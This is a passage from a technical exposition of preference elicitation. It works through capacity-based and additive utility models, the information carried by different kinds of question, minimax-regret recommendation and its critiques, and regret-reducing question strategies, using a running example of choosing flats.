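The function v is the *capacity*. It gives the empty set a weight of 0 and the set of all criteria a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight.

For the original four flats, let a be the weight of quiet alone and b the weight of nearness alone. Flat B scores 8 for quiet and 6 for nearness. The 6 points it reaches on both criteria count in full, and the 2 extra points for quiet are multiplied by a, so its utility is 6 + 2a. The other utilities are 10a (flat A), 10b (C) and 3 + 6b (D). If a + b = 1, these are the earlier formulas with w = a. If a + b is less than 1, the respondent wants both qualities together, and a flat that is strong on only one of them loses value.

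With a = b = 0.3, B is worth 6.6, D 4.8, and A and C 3 each. A system that assumes a weighted sum might ask for the value of A, get the answer 3, and set w to 0.3. It would then give nearness a weight of 0.7, value D at 7.2 and recommend it over B, although D is worth 1.8 less to the respondent on a scale from 0 to 10.

A capacity on four criteria has 2^4 − 2 = 14 unknown weights. The agency's model also has an unknown value for a "fair" grade on each of the four attributes, which brings the total to 18. With ten criteria there are 1,022 weights, so Benabbou and colleagues ask only about those that affect the decision. The Choquet integral also assumes that scores on different criteria are on a common scale, because its first step sorts them together. If the agency marks quiet so generously that an 8 for quiet is no better than a 5 for nearness, the system treats quiet as B's stronger criterion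 when it is the weaker one.

| Model | Unknown numbers for the agency's flats | Preferences it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 79 | None that depend only on the four grades |
| Additive | 7 | The value of one attribute depends on another |
| Generalized additive | 15 | Attributes interact but share no group |
| Choquet integral | 18 | A better grade makes a flat worse, or grades are not on a common scale |

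All four models take the list of attributes as given, but respondents may think in terms that are not on it. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, discuss buyers who want a "safe" car. A parent may mean air bags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean brakes and roll bars, so a single safety score would not suit both. Their system treats safety as an unknown yes-or-no function c(x) of the listed attributes and uses the utility r(x) + b · c(x), where r is an ordinary additive utility and b is a bonus for a safe car. In the same session, it asks whether the respondent considers particular cars safe and asks about b and the other weights. Learning the full definition of safety first could waste questions, because once the system knows that a safe car must have side air bags and that no car in the price range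 has them, the rest of the definition is irrelevant. A personal feature like this can also make an additive model more accurate, because one term captures an interaction between several listed attributes.

### What each kind of answer rules out

For the original four flats, the weighted sum makes the feasible utility set a range of values of w, so the effect of each kind of question is easy to see.

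| Question | Answer | Weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer B or C? | B | above 1/3 |
| Would you take A for certain, or a lottery with a 60% chance of a perfect flat? | A | 0.6 or more |
| Which of the four flats is your favourite? | B | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| How quiet would D have to be for you to like it as much as B? | 5 | 0.5 |

In a comparison query, the answer "B over C" means that 6 + 2w is greater than 10 − 10w, so w is above 1/3. Comparisons between the real flats can split the range of w only at the six values where two flats tie.

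A *bound query* can cut the range of possible values of w at any point. In a standard gamble on flat A, the respondent chooses between A and a lottery that gives her a perfect flat (10 for both scores) with probability p and otherwise a flat with 0 for both. The lottery is worth 10p and A is worth 10w, so if she takes A, w is at least p. The system chooses where to cut the range by setting p. The respondent only has to pick one of the two options, which is easier than naming the probability at which she would be indifferent. The inference depends on her valuing lotteries by expected utility, which people don't always do.

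The system can avoid lotteries by asking about an invented option. A flat that scores t for both quiet and nearness is worth t whatever w is, so a respondent who prefers A to it has a weight above t/10. Benabbou and colleagues use such questions for the Choquet integral, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. They ask the respondent to compare an imaginary option that scores 1 on some criteria and 0 on the rest with one that scores t on all of them. If the respondent prefers the first option, the set of criteria on which it scores 1 has a weight of at least t, and so does every larger set that contains it. With four criteria, one answer about quiet alone can raise the lower bounds of seven of the 14 unknown weights. Comparing two ordinary options would produce an inequality involving several weights, which is harder to compute with.

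Choosing a favourite from k options amounts to k − 1 comparisons, all won by the same option. When the respondent picks B from the four flats, she reveals that w is above 1/3 (B over C), above 0.375 (B over D) and below 0.75 (B over A). Her choice doesn't directly reveal how she orders the other three flats. A full ranking would, and so would narrow w further.

In direct adjustment, the respondent gives the quiet score q that would make D as good as B if D kept its 9 for nearness. This score satisfies wq + 9(1 − w) = 6 + 2w, so q = 11 − 3/w, and an answer of 5 means that w is 0.5. Few respondents can be that exact. If her answer is rounded and the true figure is between 4.5 and 5.5, then w is between 0.46 and 0.55, which is still a narrower range than any single choice in the table would leave. But a system that treats 5 as exact will rule out her true weight if she is even slightly off.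 A respondent whose w is below 3/11 can't answer at all, because she would prefer D to B even if D's quiet score were 0, the lowest on the scale.

When several weights are unknown, the feasible utility set has several dimensions. A yes-or-no answer removes the part of the set on one side of a straight cut, while an exact adjustment leaves only the points on the cut.

### Questions about a few attributes, and how to calibrate them

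Questions about complete outcomes are hard to answer when each outcome has many attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at a time. They therefore ask mostly *local questions*, in which the respondent considers one group of attributes and assumes all else is equal.

In an additive model, the respondent can compare levels of an attribute "all else equal", without knowing anything else about the flat. For example, she can say whether she prefers a fair grade for sunlight to a 60% chance of a good one and a 40% chance of a poor one. In a generalized additive model, she must also know the levels of any attributes that share a group with the ones in question. For {outdoor space, sunlight}, the attribute to specify is quiet, so the system would ask, "Assume the street is noisy. Would you prefer a large shady garden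 to a small sunny balcony, everything else being equal?" The noisy street is part of the *reference outcome*, a complete description of a flat that stays the same in all local questions. It may be the worst possible flat or a familiar one, such as the respondent's current flat.

A local comparison shows which of two local values is higher, and a local bound query shows whether one local value is above or below p. Neither query shows how much the group matters. Suppose fair nearness has a local value of 0.6 and good nearness has a local value of 1. Moving from fair to good then adds 0.2 to the utility if the group's weight λ is 0.5, but 0.04 if λ is 0.1. The system has to calibrate the groups against each other before it can compare a better commute with a better garden.

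Calibration requires questions about complete outcomes. For each group, the system takes the best and worst combinations of the group's attributes, sets all other attributes to their reference levels, and asks how good these two outcomes are. The difference between their utilities is the group's λ. With m groups, there are 2m of these anchor outcomes to ask about, or only m if the reference is also the worst outcome, because the bottom anchors are then all the same flat, with utility 0. In that case, the agency's three groups would need three anchors. The respondent can compare anchors with a lottery over the best and worst flats or with each other. Comparing them with each other is usually much easier. Although each anchor is a complete outcome, it differs from the reference only in the attributes of one group.

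If the reference is the worst flat, the agency's model becomes

u = λ_1 · v_1(quiet, outdoor) + λ_2 · [v_2(outdoor, sunlight) − v_2(outdoor, poor sunlight)] + λ_3 · v_3(nearness).

The subtraction removes the value that outdoor space has without sunlight, because the first group already includes it. Braziunas and Boutilier report that earlier work on regret-based elicitation had ignored calibration. Without calibration, the totals could be wrong even if every local answer were correct.

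### Time and effort

Effort depends on the type of question as well as the number of attributes. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) compared types of question in a task where people looked for a suitable job. In one minute, participants answered about 15 comparison questions, or 8 to 10 questions that asked them to rank or group the options. They rated ranking as high effort slightly more often than the other types, but more of them put it first when asked which type they wanted in a decision tool. So people don't necessarily prefer the quickest type of question. However, the participants were following a utility function that the experimenters had described to them, and ranking jobs by their own half-formed preferences may be harder.

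Comparisons remain practical with a moderate number of criteria. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), each participant answered 30 comparison queries about real mobile phone contracts with six criteria, such as free call time and data. The experiment left out pairs in which one contract was better on every criterion, because the answers would have revealed nothing about preferences.

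A system can weigh effort against information by dividing the expected gain from each question by its cost. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies this rule to problems where a designer must choose one design, each test of a design is expensive, and the weight the designer gives each objective is unknown. At every step, the program picks the action with the highest expected gain per unit of cost: testing another design (cost 5), asking a comparison query (1), or asking for a direct adjustment (1.15). The gain from a question is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the posterior over the weights is. The program therefore prefers an adjustment to a comparison only if the adjustment's expected information gain is at least 15% higher. The sections on choosing questions cover how to calculate these expected gains.

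The figure of 1.15 comes from an experiment by Haidinger, Burnat, Branke and Gutjahr (2025) with 83 roofing professionals. According to Burnat, adjustments took only about 15% more time and mental effort than comparisons. The experiment covered one occupation and one kind of task, so the ratio may not hold for, say, patients or people looking for a flat. No similar measurement supports the assumption that adjustments are also 20% noisier.

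Burnat tested the program on standard artificial problems with simulated respondents and a total budget of 500. On the hardest problem, its final choice fell short of the best design by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.90 for versions that asked only comparisons or only adjustments and 3.77 for one that asked nothing. On a somewhat easier problem, the shortfalls were 2.14, 2.24 and 2.43. Each was run only five times, and the standard deviations on the hardest problem were between 0.9 and 1.5, so the ranges overlap.

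The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of mixing question types. QUIVER asked about 36 questions per run and spent about 92% of its budget on testing designs, while the versions limited to one question type asked 347 to 400. Unlike QUIVER, those versions also chose their pairs of designs at random. Any of these differences could explain QUIVER's lead. The comparison-only and adjustment-only versions had identical average results on both problems, which suggests that the form of question made little difference there.

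As expected, QUIVER used adjustments for a smaller share of its questions when they cost more. On one of the easy problems, the share was 23% when adjustments cost the same as comparisons and 10% when they cost three times as much. But the share is sensitive to the set-up. On the same problem, it was 20% in the main experiment and 62% in the zero-fatigue runs of a separate experiment on fatigue.

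### Comparisons near indifference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Burnat uses for comparisons, a comparison carries information even when the respondent is nearly indifferent. Burnat claims that such a comparison carries none, to explain why adjustments are useful. If that were true, systems should avoid close comparisons.

The relevant measure is Fisher information, which shows how precisely an answer can locate an unknown number. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the standard formula for a comparison between x and y:

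(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ · p(1 − p),

where x − y lists the differences in the options' attributes and p is the probability that the respondent prefers x. For a given pair of options, x − y is fixed, so the information is greatest when p(1 − p) is greatest, at p = 0.5. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for players in a tournament: games between closely matched players are the most informative, and the information falls exponentially as the gap in skill grows.

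Flats B and D show the difference. B's utility exceeds D's by 8w − 3, which changes by 8 for each unit of w. With a noise level of 1, the information about w is therefore 64 · p(1 − p). This is 16 at w = 0.375, where the respondent is indifferent, and only 2.9 at w = 0.75, where she prefers B with probability 0.95. Burnat's formula uses the squared difference in utility, (8w − 3)², instead of 64, which gives 0 at indifference and 0.4 at w = 0.75. That quantity measures what the answer reveals about the overall size of the weights, which is already known because they add up to 1. The system needs to learn how the total is divided between quiet and nearness.

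The paper's formula for adjustments has a related problem. It gives an adjustment the same information for every respondent, but this is information about the reported score, not about w. If she misjudges by one point how quiet D would have to be, the estimate of w shifts by about 0.05 when w is 0.4 and by about 0.21 when w is 0.8. Neither mistake affects QUIVER's results, since the program estimates information by simulation. It even looks for pairs on which its posterior is evenly divided, the opposite of what the claim implies it should do.

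Questions with answers close to 50–50 provide little information if the options are nearly identical. For example, two flats with equal nearness scores and quiet scores that differ by 0.1 will produce such answers, but x − y is tiny, so the answers provide little information. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that differ a lot in their attributes but whose outcome is still uncertain.

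Such pairs may be hard for people, however. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that a choice is harder when the difference in value is small relative to how dissimilar the options are. This ratio predicted errors, response times and people's uncertainty about their own choices, even among pairs with the same difference in value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds that answers may split evenly because people overlook an important difference, rather than because they consider the options equally good. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the difference in utility by a factor β, and the information in an answer is proportional to β². In one set of perceptual judgements, the corresponding factor varied sixfold between people, so one person's answers could carry about 36 times as much information as another's.

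The Fisher formula with a fixed noise level doesn't account for noise that grows as the options become more dissimilar. If B and D are so dissimilar that the noise doubles, the information at indifference falls from 16 to 4. A pair of flats whose scores differ by half as much, with the original noise level, would also give 4. A system therefore gains no information by choosing more dissimilar options if the noise grows in proportion.

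## Recommending an option by minimax regret

A system that keeps a set of feasible utility functions, without assigning them probabilities, can use *minimax regret*, which recommends the option whose largest possible loss compared with the best option is smallest.

Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951 for decisions where the state of the world is uncertain. Planners still use it that way for flood defences and energy investment, often under the name "least worst regret". In elicitation, the uncertainty is about the respondent's utility function instead. Boutilier and colleagues stress that "regret" here means an amount of lost utility, not how anyone would feel about the choice.

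### Three definitions

Let U be the feasible utility set, and let x and x′ be options. The rule has three stages:

- Pairwise regret: R(x, x′, U) = the maximum of u(x′) − u(x) over all u in U. This is the most that the respondent could lose by getting x instead of x′.
- Max regret: MR(x, U) = the maximum of R(x, x′, U) over all available options x′.
- Minimax regret: MMR(U) = the minimum of MR(x, U) over all available options x.

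The *witness* for x is the pair of a rival x′ and a utility function u that produces x's max regret. The rival is always the best option under u, because a worse one would give a smaller loss.

For the four flats, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, the pairwise regrets are as follows.

| Recommended flat | Instead of A | Instead of B | Instead of C | Instead of D | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
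| A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

For example, C's utility exceeds B's by (10 − 10w) − (6 + 2w) = 4 − 12w, which has a maximum of 4 at w = 0. The system recommends B, with a minimax regret of 4. The witness is flat C with w = 0, the weight for a respondent who cares only about nearness.

B's largest loss is at w = 0 or w = 1, so only those two weights need checking. Each flat's utility is a straight line when plotted against w, so the utility of the best flat is the highest of four straight lines, which is a convex curve. Subtracting B's line leaves a convex curve, and a convex curve over an interval is highest at one of the ends. At w = 0 the best flat is worth 10 and B is worth 6, a loss of 4. At w = 1 the best flat is worth 10 and B is worth 8, a loss of 2. With several unknown weights, the feasible utility set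 is a many-sided solid instead of an interval, and the largest loss is at one of its corners.

More answers cannot increase the minimax regret, because they only remove utility functions from the set. If the respondent prefers B to D, w is between 0.375 and 1. B's maximum regret falls to 2 (at w = 1) and A's falls to 3 (at w = 0.375), so the recommendation is still B.

### When there are too many options to list

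With n options there are n(n − 1) pairwise regrets, or 9,900 for 100 options. If utility is linear in the unknown weights, each regret can be found by solving a linear program that maximises the difference in utility subject to the inequalities that the answers imply. A computer can solve 9,900 small linear programs, but solving one for every pair of the 61.9 billion configurations in the car-rental problem is impractical.

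Pairwise regret is easiest to compute when the system has a separate lower and upper bound for each utility. It is then the upper bound for x′ minus the lower bound for x. This can overstate the loss if the utilities depend on each other. After the answer "B over D", flat A is worth between 3.75 and 10 and flat B between 6.75 and 8, so the bounds alone give B a regret of 10 − 6.75 = 3.25. The true regret is 2, because A is worth 10 only at w = 1, where B is worth 8.

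For a generalized additive model, Boutilier and colleagues put bounds on the entries of the small tables and add up the regret from each group. In the regret of choosing x over x′, a group contributes the upper bound for x′ minus the lower bound for x if the two options have different levels in that group, and nothing if they have the same levels. Two flats with the same grade for nearness therefore have no regret from nearness, even if how much the respondent values it is unknown. When the system also has to calibrate the groups, answers that link different groups turn the pairwise regret into a quadratic program, as Braziunas and Boutilier show.

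The search for the best recommendation is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 describe the recommended option, and an ordinary number M stands for its max regret. The program minimises M, subject to one constraint for every available rival x′:

M ≥ R(x, x′, U).

Further constraints exclude impossible products, such as a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine. The number of unknowns is manageable because it grows with the size of the utility tables, but 61.9 billion constraints are far too many.

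*Constraint generation* solves the program with only a few of them:

1. Start with a short list of rivals, which can be a single arbitrary option.
2. Find the option x with the smallest max regret against the rivals on the list. Call this regret m.
3. Compute the true max regret r of x against all available options, and find its witness.
4. If r is greater than m, add the witness to the list and go back to step 2. If the two are equal, recommend x.

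Suppose the list for the flats starts with A alone. The system proposes A, which has no regret against itself, so m = 0. But A's true max regret is 10, with C at w = 0 as the witness, so the system adds C to the list. Against A and C, the max regrets are 10 for A, 4 for B, 10 for C and 7 for D. The system now proposes B with m = 4, finds that B's true max regret is also 4, and stops without having to add B or D as rivals.

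At every round, m is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because shortening the list of rivals cannot raise an option's max regret. The true max regret r of x is an upper bound, because the system could stop and recommend x. If time runs out, the max regret of the current proposal x is therefore at most r − m above the minimax regret.

In experiments by Boutilier and colleagues, the lists of constraints stayed very short. They generated random problems in which each attribute had at most five values and each utility table covered at most three attributes. On average, the procedure needed 7 of 278,864 constraints with 10 attributes, and 47 of about 2.8 × 10^16 with 30 attributes. They also tested two more realistic problems, with bounds they chose by hand. The procedure needed 63 constraints and 15 seconds for the rental cars, and 7 constraints and about half a second for 47.8 million possible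 houses.

Boutilier and colleagues attribute these small numbers largely to the structure of the utility functions. In the worst case the procedure has to add every constraint, and in the random problems both the running time and the number of constraints grew exponentially with the number of attributes. But both fell exponentially as the bounds tightened, so the computation gets faster as the respondent answers more questions. The system can also start each new computation with the witnesses from the previous one, because a single answer usually changes the problem only slightly.

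Comparison queries complicate step 3 because an answer like "B over D" relates the utilities of two options without giving separate bounds. The system therefore has to search for the rival and the utility function together. This multiplies two unknowns, the value of a table entry and the 0-or-1 variable that shows whether the rival uses that entry. Boutilier and colleagues replace the product with a new variable Y. One constraint keeps Y from exceeding the entry's value, and another forces Y to 0 when the rival doesn't use the entry. Maximising regret pushes Y up to the value of the product, and the problem is again a mixed-integer program.

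For some problems, such as planning a tour of 300 cities with several objectives, even finding the best option for a known utility function is hard. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) generates many possible sets of weights, uses an existing solver to find a good option for each, and computes minimax regret only among these options. This is much faster, but the guarantee is weaker because an option outside the pool could be better than the recommended one by more than the computed regret.

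### A guarantee without a prior

The main argument for the rule is that it limits the respondent's loss without requiring a probability distribution over utility functions. If the system recommends B, she loses at most 4, whatever her weight. The average loss over any population of respondents is therefore also at most 4. If all weights were equally likely, the average loss from recommending B would be 0.94.

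This guarantee can fail if an answer is wrong. Suppose a respondent with w = 0.6 makes a mistake in a standard gamble, causing the system to rule out values of w above 0.45. It will recommend D and report a max regret of 1, but she will lose 1.8, because B is worth 7.2 to her and D only 5.4. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) criticised the regret-based systems of the time for being unable to handle inaccurate or contradictory answers.

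The rule's independence from a prior is also debatable. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes the rule as a game against Nature, which chooses the probability distribution that maximises expected regret. If this game has an equilibrium, the minimax-regret choice also maximises expected utility under Nature's distribution, called the *least favourable prior*.

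For the flats, an equilibrium exists only if the system may choose at random. It then recommends B with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4, which reduces the largest expected regret from 4 to 3.25. The least favourable prior assigns probability 5/8 to a respondent who cares only about nearness and 3/8 to one who cares only about quiet. A letting agency would not believe this about its clients. The prior also depends on which options are available, as Lim and Park point out for such problems in general. Removing flat B raises the probability of the respondent who cares only about quiet from 3/8 to 9/16. The rule can therefore be used without stating a prior, but it can make the same recommendations as someone whose prior is very implausible.

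### Caution

Many people find the rule too cautious because it considers only the largest regret. Part of this criticism applies to a different rule, which limits the worst total outcome instead. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, separates the two with an example from Hodges and Lehmann. A person sees several tosses of a possibly biased coin and then predicts the next toss with a number between 0 and 1, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. She pays a fine equal to the square of her error. To minimize the largest expected fine, she would always have to name 1/2, which is absurd after 100 heads in a row.

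Regret is the part of the fine she could have avoided by knowing the coin's bias. To minimise her largest expected regret, she has to use the tosses she has seen. After 100 tosses, that minimum is about 0.002. If she always names 1/2, her expected regret can be as high as 0.25.

But Savage also gives an example where minimax regret itself is too cautious. Someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses. The usual estimate, the share of heads, has a largest expected loss about 0.6% higher than that of the minimax-regret estimate. However, its expected loss is lower than the minimax-regret estimate's unless the true chance is within about 0.04 of 1/2, and it is 36% lower when the true chance is 0.8. Most people would accept a slightly worse worst case in exchange for this, and Savage concludes that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb".

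Boutilier and colleagues reply that a system doesn't have to accept a high max regret if it can ask more questions. In their experiments, max regret often fell close to zero. This reply is less useful when the system can ask only two or three questions.

### The initial bounds and the utility scale

The ends of the feasible range can decide the recommendation even if few respondents are near them. Suppose the agency assumes that w is between 0 and 0.85. D's max regret is then 4.6 and B's is 4, so the system recommends B. If the agency lowers the upper limit to 0.8, D's max regret falls to 3.8 and the system recommends D, although B is better than D over more than half the range (every weight above 0.375).

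Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, find the same problem in planning. When a decision consists of n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n power stations, at most n + 1 of the scenarios determine the minimax choice. They argue that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often depend instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

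One remedy is to add weak information about probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a version in which the planner states only that certain extreme scenarios are less likely than certain core ones. The rule then minimises the largest expected regret over all distributions consistent with that statement. Suppose the agency considers weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and says that neither extreme weight is more likely than the middle one. The largest expected regret is then 2 for B and 2.4 for D, so the system recommends B. Without that statement, the figures would be 4 and 3.8, and the system would recommend D.

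The recommendation also depends on the utility scale, because the rule compares losses under different utility functions. So far, the scale has run from 0 for the worst possible flat to 10 for a perfect one. The agency could instead give each possible respondent's favourite flat on the list a value of 1 and her least favourite a value of 0. With w between 0 and 0.8, B's max regret would then be 0.4 and D's would be 0.63, so the system would recommend B instead of D.

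Fixing the best and worst outcomes at least gives the numbers a meaning. On the original scale, a regret of 4 is as bad for the respondent as a drop of 40 percentage points in her chance of getting the perfect flat rather than the worst one. But the rule also treats a loss of 4 for someone with w = 0 as equal to a loss of 4 for someone with w = 1, and fixing the scale doesn't justify that. The difficulty is smaller when money is a good measure of utility. If the tables contain the amounts that the respondent would pay for each feature, regret is the most she could lose, measured in money.

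### Adding or removing an unchosen option

The best-known objection is that minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. Suppose the respondent turns down flat A in favour of a lottery with a 45% chance of a perfect flat, so w is between 0 and 0.45.

| Flat | Loss at w = 0 | Loss at w = 0.45 | Max regret | Max regret without B |
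|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| C | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The system recommends D. Then another client takes B, and the system switches to C. At w = 0.45, B was the best flat, worth 6.9, and C was worth 5.5, a loss of 1.4. With B gone, the best flat at that weight is D, worth 6.3, so C's loss falls to 0.8. D's max regret is still 1, because it comes from the comparison with C at w = 0. When the system compares just two flats, C has a lower max regret than any of the others, but when all four are on the list, the system recommends D.

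Savage, who credits this objection to Herman Chernoff, compares such a decision maker to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. No single ranking of the options can reproduce such choices, so *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) represents them with a choice function, which specifies the acceptable options separately for every possible list.

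The violation also lets sellers manipulate the system. Anderson and Zachary warn about this in cases where firms submit competing projects. A landlord who wants to let flat D could also list B, which would change the recommendation from C to D, and he would never have to let B to this client.

However, adding an option cannot change the choice among the others unless it is strictly best under some feasible utility function. For w between 0 and 0.45, flat A is never strictly best, so removing it changes none of the other flats' max regrets. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the rule is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a clearly inferior product to make a similar one look more attractive.

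Pairwise choices can also form a cycle when several weights are unknown. Suppose flat E scores 3, 3 and 0 for quiet, sunlight and nearness, flat F scores 1, 4 and 1, and flat G scores 2, 2 and 2. The system has no information about the weights. Between E and F, the max regret is 1 for E and 2 for F, so the system recommends E. By the same calculation, it recommends F over G and G over E. When all three are available, each has a max regret of 2.

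Savage accepts that it would be absurd to claim the rule finds the best option, but says he knows of nobody who claims this. Following a rule that always ranks options consistently and meets his other conditions for rational choice amounts to using probabilities, and people use minimax regret because they can't or won't supply those. He adds that the inconsistency seems natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. We can imagine a similar committee in which each member has one of the possible weights. When B is on the list, the member with w = 0.45 gives up more by accepting C, so D becomes the better compromise.

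The violation matters less in elicitation when less regret is left. With B on the list, the respondent in the example can lose at most 1 if the system recommends D and at most 1.4 if it recommends C, a difference of only 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. An option with zero max regret is best for every feasible utility function, and it remains best whichever other options are removed.

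## Choosing questions that lower the worst-case regret

Before the first answer, a system that recommends flat B can guarantee only that the respondent loses at most 4. It has to ask questions to lower that bound, and when it can ask only a few, the choice of questions matters a lot. The strategies in this section all stop once minimax regret is low enough, but they pick the next question differently.

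### Halving the largest gap

The simplest strategy that Boutilier and colleagues propose uses bound queries. The system keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unknown number in the utility model, and the difference between the bounds is that number's *gap*. Under *halve largest gap*, the system asks whether the number with the largest gap lies above the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the gap.

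For the four flats, w is the only unknown number, so the first question is whether w is above 0.5. If it is, minimax regret falls from 4 to 2. If it isn't, minimax regret falls to 1 and the system recommends D.

This strategy is guaranteed to reduce minimax regret to ε with about n · log2(m/ε) questions. Here n is the number of unknown numbers in the model, and m is the sum of the largest gaps, one from each utility table.

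1. *Minimax regret is never more than m.* Let x be the available option whose utility has the highest upper bound. No rival can be worth more than that upper bound, and x can't be worth less than its own lower bound. So the max regret of x is at most the difference between its two bounds. This difference is a sum of one gap from each table, so it is at most m. Minimax regret is no larger than the max regret of x.
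2. *Every n questions halve m.* Suppose all the gaps start at the same size g. The system picks numbers whose gap is still g until none are left, which takes n questions. All gaps are then g/2, and m is half what it was. After k rounds of n questions, m has shrunk to m/2^k, which equals ε when k = log2(m/ε).

If the gaps start at different sizes, the second step works with T, the sum of all n gaps, in place of m. Before its jth question, the system has not asked about at least one of the j numbers with the widest initial gaps. The jth question therefore removes at least half of the jth widest initial gap, and n questions remove at least T/2. Boutilier and colleagues use m throughout, but their second step is guaranteed to hold only if the gaps start equal or each table has a single unknown number.

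The guarantee is weak in practice. With 150 unknown numbers, dividing the limit on regret by eight takes three rounds, or 450 questions. Boutilier and colleagues note that regret cannot fall any faster when utility is additive, all gaps are equal and every combination of attributes is available.

But many combinations are usually unavailable, and the strategy ignores this. Suppose a client would pay extra rent for three features, and the system knows only a range for each: £0 to £300 a month for a swimming pool, £0 to £180 for a garden and £50 to £150 for a parking space. Two flats are available, identical except that one has a garden and the other has parking. Neither has a pool. The system asks first about the pool (a gap of £300), then about the garden (£180), then about the pool again (£150), although neither pool question can affect the recommendation.

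### Asking about the recommended option and its witness

The *current solution* strategy avoids this waste by asking only about the two options that determine the minimax regret:

1. Find the option with the smallest max regret, and its witness.
2. List the unknown numbers that enter into the utility of either option.
3. Ask whether the one with the largest gap lies above its midpoint.

In the example with the pool, recommending the flat with parking could cost the client 180 − 50 = £130 a month, and recommending the flat with the garden could cost her £150. The system would therefore recommend the flat with parking, with the garden flat as the witness. It first asks whether the garden is worth more than £90 to her. If she says no, the most she could lose falls to 90 − 50 = £40. If she says yes, the system switches to the garden flat, and the most she could lose is 150 − 90 = £60.

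A "no" lowers the most that the witness could be worth, which directly lowers the regret of the current recommendation. A "yes" leaves that regret at £130 and helps only because another option now has lower regret. Boutilier and colleagues point out that an answer like this "yes" may not lower minimax regret at all.

The strategy can also use comparison queries, in which the system asks the respondent to choose between the recommended option and the witness. For the four flats, the first question is "B or C?", which splits the range at w = 1/3. If she prefers C, the system recommends C and minimax regret falls from 4 to 1/3. If she prefers B, minimax regret falls to 2 and the new witness is flat A at w = 1, so the next question is "B or A?". An answer of "A" leaves no regret, and an answer of "B" leaves 1/3, because D is still slightly better than B for weights just above 1/3.

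Finding the minimax-regret option can take a long time when there are billions of options. The *optimistic-pessimistic* strategy replaces this search with two easier ones. The system finds the option that would be best if every unknown number were at its upper bound (the optimistic option) and the one that would be best if every unknown number were at its lower bound (the pessimistic option). It then asks about the largest gap in either. The optimistic option is a likely witness because it could be worth a great deal, and the pessimistic option is a likely recommendation because it can't turn out very badly. Among the flats, B has the highest lower bound, 6, while A and C share the highest upper bound, 10. So the system would pick B and either A or C, much as the *current solution* strategy does.

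### Tests on rental cars and houses

Boutilier and colleagues compared these strategies on simulated customers, using bound queries. They did 45 runs per problem. In each run, they drew a utility function at random from within the initial bounds, and the customer answered every question according to it.

On the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at about 18% of the value of the best car. The current-solution strategy reduced it to below 2% after 80 questions and nearly to zero after 160. Halving the largest gap did much worse, which Boutilier and colleagues attribute to questions about cars that don't exist. The utility model in these runs had 150 parameters, compared with 435 in the tests of computing time. On the house-choosing problem, the current-solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies both reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

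Two other strategies help explain why. In the first, the system asks about the available option whose utility is most uncertain. This did clearly better than halving on the cars because it ignores impossible combinations, but it was still well behind the current-solution strategy. A very uncertain option may have no chance of being recommended or of being the witness, so knowing that it exists is not enough. In the second, the system tries to lower the optimistic option's upper bound below the runner-up's. This made almost no progress because the upper bounds fell too slowly.

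The time needed to choose each question varied widely.

| Strategy | Car rental | House |
|---|---|---|
| Current solution | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Current solution with a five-second limit | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

At 83 seconds each, 160 questions would keep a customer waiting for more than three and a half hours, not counting the time she spends answering. A limit of five seconds per question cuts the wait to about 13 minutes. Under this limit the system has to use an approximate recommendation and witness, but the resulting questions lowered regret almost as fast. The figures for optimistic-pessimistic leave out the occasional minimax computation the system needs to determine when to stop.

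Even 80 questions are far too many for someone renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues chose such large problems to test the limits of computation, and they consider 160 questions reasonable only when a lot is at stake. The strategies also assume perfect answers. They never ask a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones, so if a real customer makes a mistake, the system cannot detect it. Boutilier and colleagues did not test the comparison form of the current solution strategy, although they expected it to work well.

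### Looking one question ahead

The current solution strategy is a rule of thumb. A more thorough approach is to calculate the minimax regret after each answer to every possible question, then ask the question with the best results. This is *myopically optimal*, meaning that the system chooses each question as if it were the last. It is also slow, because with 150 parameters and two answers to each question, the system has to solve 300 minimax problems before each question. At the speed of the car-rental runs, that would take about seven hours per question. Boutilier and colleagues could therefore test it only on small problems with ten attributes, where the current solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies reduced regret almost as fast.

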